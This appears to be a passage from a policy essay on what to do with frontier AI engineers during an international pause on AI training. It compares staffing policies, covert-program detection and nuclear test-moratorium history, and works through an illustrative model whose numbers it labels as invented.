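Automating research would reduce the number of people who could expose a program. Suppose AI agents replaced all but 20 of the 150 engineers. With *p* at 0.5%, the chance of exposure within three years would fall from 90% to 26%. If a chip shortage stretched the work to ten years, the chance would rise to 63%. But the 20 who remained would probably be the most loyal, so *p* would fall along with *n*.

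The AI agents of late 2026 still needed experts to direct them, so a covert program that started then would have had to recruit a team of experts. With more capable agents, a program would involve mainly the people who approved it, built its data center and kept it running. Few of them would appear on a register of former frontier researchers, so inspectors relying on that register would be watching the wrong people.

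Inspectors could monitor the AI systems instead. Scher points out that these are considerably harder to detect than human researchers, but that monitoring software closely raises fewer moral and legal objections. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. It would also fail if someone retrained the systems to cooperate.

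Reliable lie detection would help more, because inspectors could learn a lot by questioning the few officials who would have had to approve a program. The CIA and the NSA require their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. The AI Futures Project wants to speed up research on better lie detectors, as long as the research is open and no single company or government can control the technology. Even then, a government with a covert program could use the same detectors on its own engineers to find whistleblowers before they reached an inspector.

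## Should frontier teams be kept together or allowed to disperse?

Inspectors could watch a frontier team in one building much more easily than the same people at fifty employers. But an intact team could restart frontier training within days if its government broke the agreement. Every policy for idled engineers has to balance easier monitoring against the risk of a quick restart, and the best balance depends on whether the pause is meant to last weeks, years or decades.

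### Five policies

| Policy | Know-how decay | Proliferation | Breakout by the team's own government | Yearly cost | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact teams on safety research | Slow | Low | Fast | Up to $5 billion, plus chips | Few sites, but hard to judge |
| Intact teams on existing products | Moderate | Low | Fast | Companies pay | Few sites |
| International laboratory | Slow | High among members, low elsewhere | Slower, unless the host seizes it | High | Easiest |
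| Paid leave or funded placements | Fast for teams, slower for individuals | Moderate | Slow | Up to $5 billion | Hard |
| Unmanaged dispersal | Fast | High | Slowest | Almost nothing | Hardest |

These ratings are judgments, because nobody has tried any of the policies on AI engineers for more than a few weeks. The cost estimates are based on $1 million a year for each of 5,000 engineers.

Safety research would keep a team closest to its old work. Studying how a model learns to deceive its graders, for example, requires training models and varying the training, so researchers would still practice many of the same skills at a smaller scale. An inspector would therefore have to judge the purpose of each experiment.

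Teams that maintained existing products would lose more of their research judgment, but their cluster operators would stay in practice and customer revenue would fund them. The teams would also work every day on the machines that anyone violating the pause would need.

Several of Scher's proposed checks depend on engineers having a common employer. For instance, AI systems could screen all of a company's code for forbidden methods, and five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no restricted research was under way. Keeping teams together would also require fewer auditors. With one American and one Chinese auditor for each team or host institution, the coalition would need 40 auditors if the 5,000 engineers stayed in twenty teams, but 2,000 if they took funded placements at 1,000 universities and companies.

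An international laboratory would have American and Chinese engineers work together, so each side could see what the other was doing. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose, and a laboratory founded early could preserve the skills that project would need. But its members would teach one another, so the country with the better engineers would lose some of its lead. Members could also steal designs, as A.Q. Khan did when he took centrifuge designs from a consortium of several countries.

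The MIRI Technical Governance Team favors funded placements in safer research, but leaves open whether colleagues would move together. This matters because ten members of a pretraining team who moved to the same university would still make up most of a team. Paid leave would separate them more thoroughly and let their skills fade, though it would give inspectors no workplace to visit.

Unmanaged dispersal would break up teams fastest and cost the public almost nothing. Most people would probably find permitted jobs, but the government would have little idea who had not.

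Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, most teams would continue frontier research, so their know-how would barely decay. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he wanted companies to publish essentially everything about how they train models. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, argues that this would make cheating much easier to spot, because researchers at rival companies could see the work and complain. METR now has to send companies questionnaires, which a friend of the author compared to checking a building's security by asking about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

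Openness would make an engineer's secrets worth less to a foreign buyer, but only because the buyer could read them for free. Companies would also lose some of their most valuable property and the United States would lose much of its lead, as the blog concedes. Openness would do little for a full pause, because there would be no frontier research to publish.

### Why a company might refuse to pause

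Companies have their own reasons to keep teams together. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the fear of losing staff also discourages companies from pausing. If one company stops frontier training alone, the people who worked on it can join a rival that hasn't stopped. They tend to be among the company's highest-status employees, and they know its secrets. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. A chief executive who expected a similar revolt would be reluctant to announce a pause.

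The essay says its author knows almost nothing about how AI companies govern themselves, and it gives no example of a pause that failed for this reason. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to test the argument.

An international pause would remove most of the problem, since rivals would stop too. Staff could still make an agreement harder to reach, because companies whose best people dreaded a pause would have a reason to lobby against one.

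The essay recommends early warning, an up-to-date plan for reassigning people, and up to several years of paid leave for unhappy employees. Early warning would be risky before an international pause, because it would also give engineers time to copy files or accept an offer abroad. A suggestion in the discussion under the essay avoids this risk. Every employee could have a "pause role," a project to join if frontier training stopped. A reader added that people who run servers or clean data mostly don't care what the work is for, so the company would need new projects mainly for its relatively few researchers.

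Another reader wanted companies to pay staff in money that would keep its value during a pause. Someone who agreed suggested that companies also look into buying back shares they had already given to staff. Anthropic could no longer afford a full buyback, because its employees' stock was worth much more than its cash.

One critic in the discussion doubted that paying experts to stay idle would work for long, because tens of thousands of newcomers would learn the field. That objection is strong when one company pauses alone, but much weaker in an international pause, when newcomers in participating countries couldn't practice on large runs either.

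### Nuclear laboratories without tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban, but the American weapons laboratories stayed open. Ogle (1985), who had helped lead the testing staff at Los Alamos, writes in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* that in mid-1959 the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, planned to move about 10% of them to other programs over the next year. Ogle also reports that the Army unit that ran the base for Pacific tests shrank from about 1,000 people at the end of 1958 to 20 a year later, as a contractor took over a much smaller operation.

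The Livermore laboratory's Plowshare program sought to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging harbors. Its explosives and measurements were similar to those for weapons, so it kept some designers and experimenters busy on closely related work. Ogle writes that disguising a weapons test as a Plowshare test would have been very simple, and that officials thought it improper to admit this. But the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission thought a competent scientist could tell the difference by looking at the instruments. Inspectors of AI safety research might similarly learn more from what an experiment measured than from its training code.

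No Plowshare explosion took place until December 1961, and some people left in the meantime. Time's *The Atom* describes frustrated specialists who got what they could from old data and devised theories they couldn't test, while others drifted into different fields. A few could be recalled. Shelton writes in *Reflections of a Nuclear Weaponeer* that he left the Defense Department to do weapons research at an aircraft company, then returned when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

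The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on September 1, 1961, and set off 45 explosions in 65 days. It had evidently prepared carefully while test-ban talks went on. This is the nearest historical example of an intact organization breaking out of a pause, although the testing moratorium was voluntary and had no inspectors.

The United States carried out an underground test two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, but needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. Its designers had kept working and, according to Time, had developed some 30 weapons since 1958 that they now wanted to test fully. But the government had dismantled most of the field organization, and the foreword to Ogle's history calls the return to testing "technically agonizing" and very expensive. Politics caused part of the delay, but an AI laboratory that kept its pretraining researchers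 and let its cluster operators go might be just as unready to resume training.

Intact laboratories can also push to end a pause. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) attributes the end of the nuclear testing moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides of the Cold War. Edward Teller of Livermore was one of the most persistent American advocates of testing. An AI company with a frontier team on its payroll would have a similar interest in restarting training.

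The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground. To reassure generals and senators, the Kennedy administration promised to maintain modern laboratories that would attract and keep scientists, and to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. The laboratories kept their skills, but they also carried out hundreds more tests underground.

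Readiness for atmospheric tests was harder to maintain. Los Alamos scientists flew the program's instrumented aircraft to observe solar eclipses, which gave the crews some practice. But according to the foreword to Ogle's book, by 1985 underground testing sustained only a small fraction of the capability needed for atmospheric tests. Similarly, the AI training runs allowed during a pause might preserve only part of the skill needed for a run a thousand times larger.

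The United States also stopped underground tests after September 1992. It paid the laboratories to maintain existing weapons with simulations and smaller experiments under a program called stockpile stewardship. The program cost about $4.5 billion a year in the late 1990s, close to the cost of employing all 5,000 AI engineers, although that budget also covered factories and very large machines.

The laboratories survived and kept recruiting, but the people who had conducted nuclear tests grew old. *America's Nuclear Test Readiness Posture* thanks retired scientists for passing on their lessons so that the next generation could carry out a test if asked. Stewardship has kept institutions that could learn to test again, but it is less clear that it has kept teams that already know how.

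### Is an intact team dry tinder?

Tom Davidson objects to Plan A on similar grounds in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A would hold back better algorithms while computing power grew about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson calls this growing stock of computing power "dry tinder". Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so the explosion would be 25 times faster than without the extra chips if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A violator could also use all the algorithms that the deal had banned.

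Davidson's argument is about chips and algorithms, so it applies to teams only by analogy. A team can also make a broken agreement more dangerous, but it doesn't grow a hundredfold in three years. At best, it loses its skills slowly. Still, chips and teams are more dangerous together, because a violator with only one would have to wait for the other.

An agreement could well fail. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports Plan A's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant yearly risk, that means about 28% within five years. A full pause might do better or worse, but governments should choose a staffing policy they could live with if the pause failed.

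Another part of Davidson's argument favors keeping teams. He recommends starting with whatever is easiest to reverse. He thinks governments should hold back chips first, because they can easily add more later but will hate to destroy them. Dispersing a team is harder to reverse than keeping it, because a government could close a laboratory next year if it became too dangerous but couldn't easily reassemble one that had scattered. However, closing the laboratory could also be hard, since companies would resist losing a valuable team just as they would resist losing a data center.

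In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one participant argued that governments should break up chip companies' teams so that their shared knowledge is lost, and destroy the chip factories, their most advanced machines and many existing accelerators. The participant expected rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a failed agreement.

A member of the group replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about covert projects. One with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, but might gain a large one if everyone else had stopped. Dispersing AI teams has the same drawback, because the more thoroughly legal teams break up, the further ahead a secret team would be. Inspectors would also have fewer experts to help them find it.

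### A worked example with invented numbers

All the values in this example are invented. A pause idles 5,000 engineers for five years. Those in intact teams lose 5% of their skill each year, and those outside the teams lose 20%. If frontier training resumes, everyone in the teams is available, but only half of the other engineers can be recalled. Each engineer's yearly chance of joining a prohibited project is 0.1% in the teams and 0.4% outside them.

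Let *k* be the share of engineers who stay in teams and *t* the length of the pause in years. The skill available at the end, counted in fully skilled engineers, is

5,000 × [*k* × 0.95ᵗ + (1 − *k*) × 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ]

and the number who join prohibited projects is

5,000 × [*k* × (1 − 0.999ᵗ) + (1 − *k*) × (1 − 0.996ᵗ)].

In this example, raising the share who stay together from 20% to 80% more than doubles the number of fully skilled engineers, from about 1,430 to about 3,260. The larger total consists of 3,095 engineers from the teams and 164 recalled outsiders. The number of people who join prohibited projects falls by more than half, from 84 to about 40.

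Keeping teams together would preserve more skill under almost any assumptions. Intact teams would have to lose more than 30% of their skill a year before dispersal preserved more. The example understates the advantage of keeping teams together because it assumes that recalled outsiders could work together at once. The evidence from investment analysts suggests that they couldn't.

The result for prohibited projects depends more on the assumptions. If good permitted jobs and the threat of prosecution cut the outside rate to 0.1%, 25 people would join prohibited projects whatever the policy. The ranking would reverse if whole teams were likely enough to move into prohibited work together. Suppose the 4,000 engineers who stay are in twenty teams of 200. Dispersal would send fewer people to prohibited projects if each team had more than about a 0.3% chance per year of moving as a group, which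 is only about a 6% chance each year that any of the twenty does so. A government could cause such a move by giving one company a secret order.

A government planning a careful restart would prefer that 3,260 skilled engineers remain rather than 1,430, while a rival that fears a breakout would prefer the smaller number. Even 1,430 is more than nine times David Luan's estimate of how many people could be trusted to lead a frontier project, so a determined government would still have enough people after dispersal. Dispersal would mainly delay the government while it found them and they learned to work together again.

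The time needed to reassemble a dispersed team could still matter. A frontier run on 150,000 H100s would take only about two and a half months, so a year spent reassembling the team first would give other states several times as long to respond.

### Weeks, years or decades

The same invented rates give very different results for pauses of different lengths. A person who joins a prohibited project after fifteen years brings much less skill than one who joins in the first month, so the last two columns weight each person by the skill they still have when they join.

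| Length of pause | Skill left, 80% kept | Skill left, 20% kept | Skill lost to prohibited projects, 80% kept | Skill lost to prohibited projects, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4,460 | 2,940 | 1 | 2 |
| Five years | 3,260 | 1,430 | 31 | 58 |
| Twenty years | 1,440 | 380 | 70 | 91 |

In a pause of a few weeks, skills barely fade and almost nobody has time to join a prohibited project. Nearly all the loss comes from people who take other jobs and don't come back, so companies should keep everyone, as Anthropic did during its six-week delay. Breakout is hardly a separate danger in such a short pause, since everyone expects to restart soon.

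A pause of several years is the hardest case. The argument for keeping teams together is strong at the beginning, when their members would otherwise all look for work at once. The science centers for Soviet weapons experts opened too late to help with this problem. After a year or two, governments would have to decide whether to keep the teams together, depending on which danger worried them more. If they expected to restart training under joint supervision, they could let the teams do safety research with auditors present. If they mainly feared that a rival would break out of the pause, they could agree to move people gradually into separate placements.

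Neither the United States nor China would want to disperse its teams alone, and a country that did would have good reason to leave the agreement. The staffing rules would therefore have to be part of the deal and apply to both. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would require a state that withdrew to spend twelve months helping to neutralize its chip clusters and other assets that could produce superintelligence. The state's teams would still know how to use such clusters after inspectors had disabled them.

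Scher and colleagues think a pause might have to last decades, because a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. The longer the pause lasts, the less keeping teams together helps prevent proliferation. Members of intact teams are less likely to leave, but those who do leave take more skill with them. At the example's rates, prohibited projects eventually gain about the same amount of skill under either policy.

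The original members would also retire, so a team could survive only by teaching young engineers a skill the agreement forbade anyone to use. The United States did something like this with its nuclear laboratories, at great expense, because it wanted to keep its weapons. States that wanted a thirty-year halt to frontier training would have little reason to do the same. They would do better to let most teams dissolve slowly and support a small international laboratory to advise inspectors.

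Perhaps nobody will know in advance how long a pause will last. President Eisenhower announced the 1958 moratorium for one year, with possible extensions, and it lasted almost three. In mid-1959 Bradbury put the chance of ever resuming tests at about 50%, according to Ogle, and tried to run Los Alamos so that it could change course abruptly. Directors of AI laboratories could face the same uncertainty every time a pause came up for renewal, and each renewal would make it harder to persuade a good engineer to wait another year.
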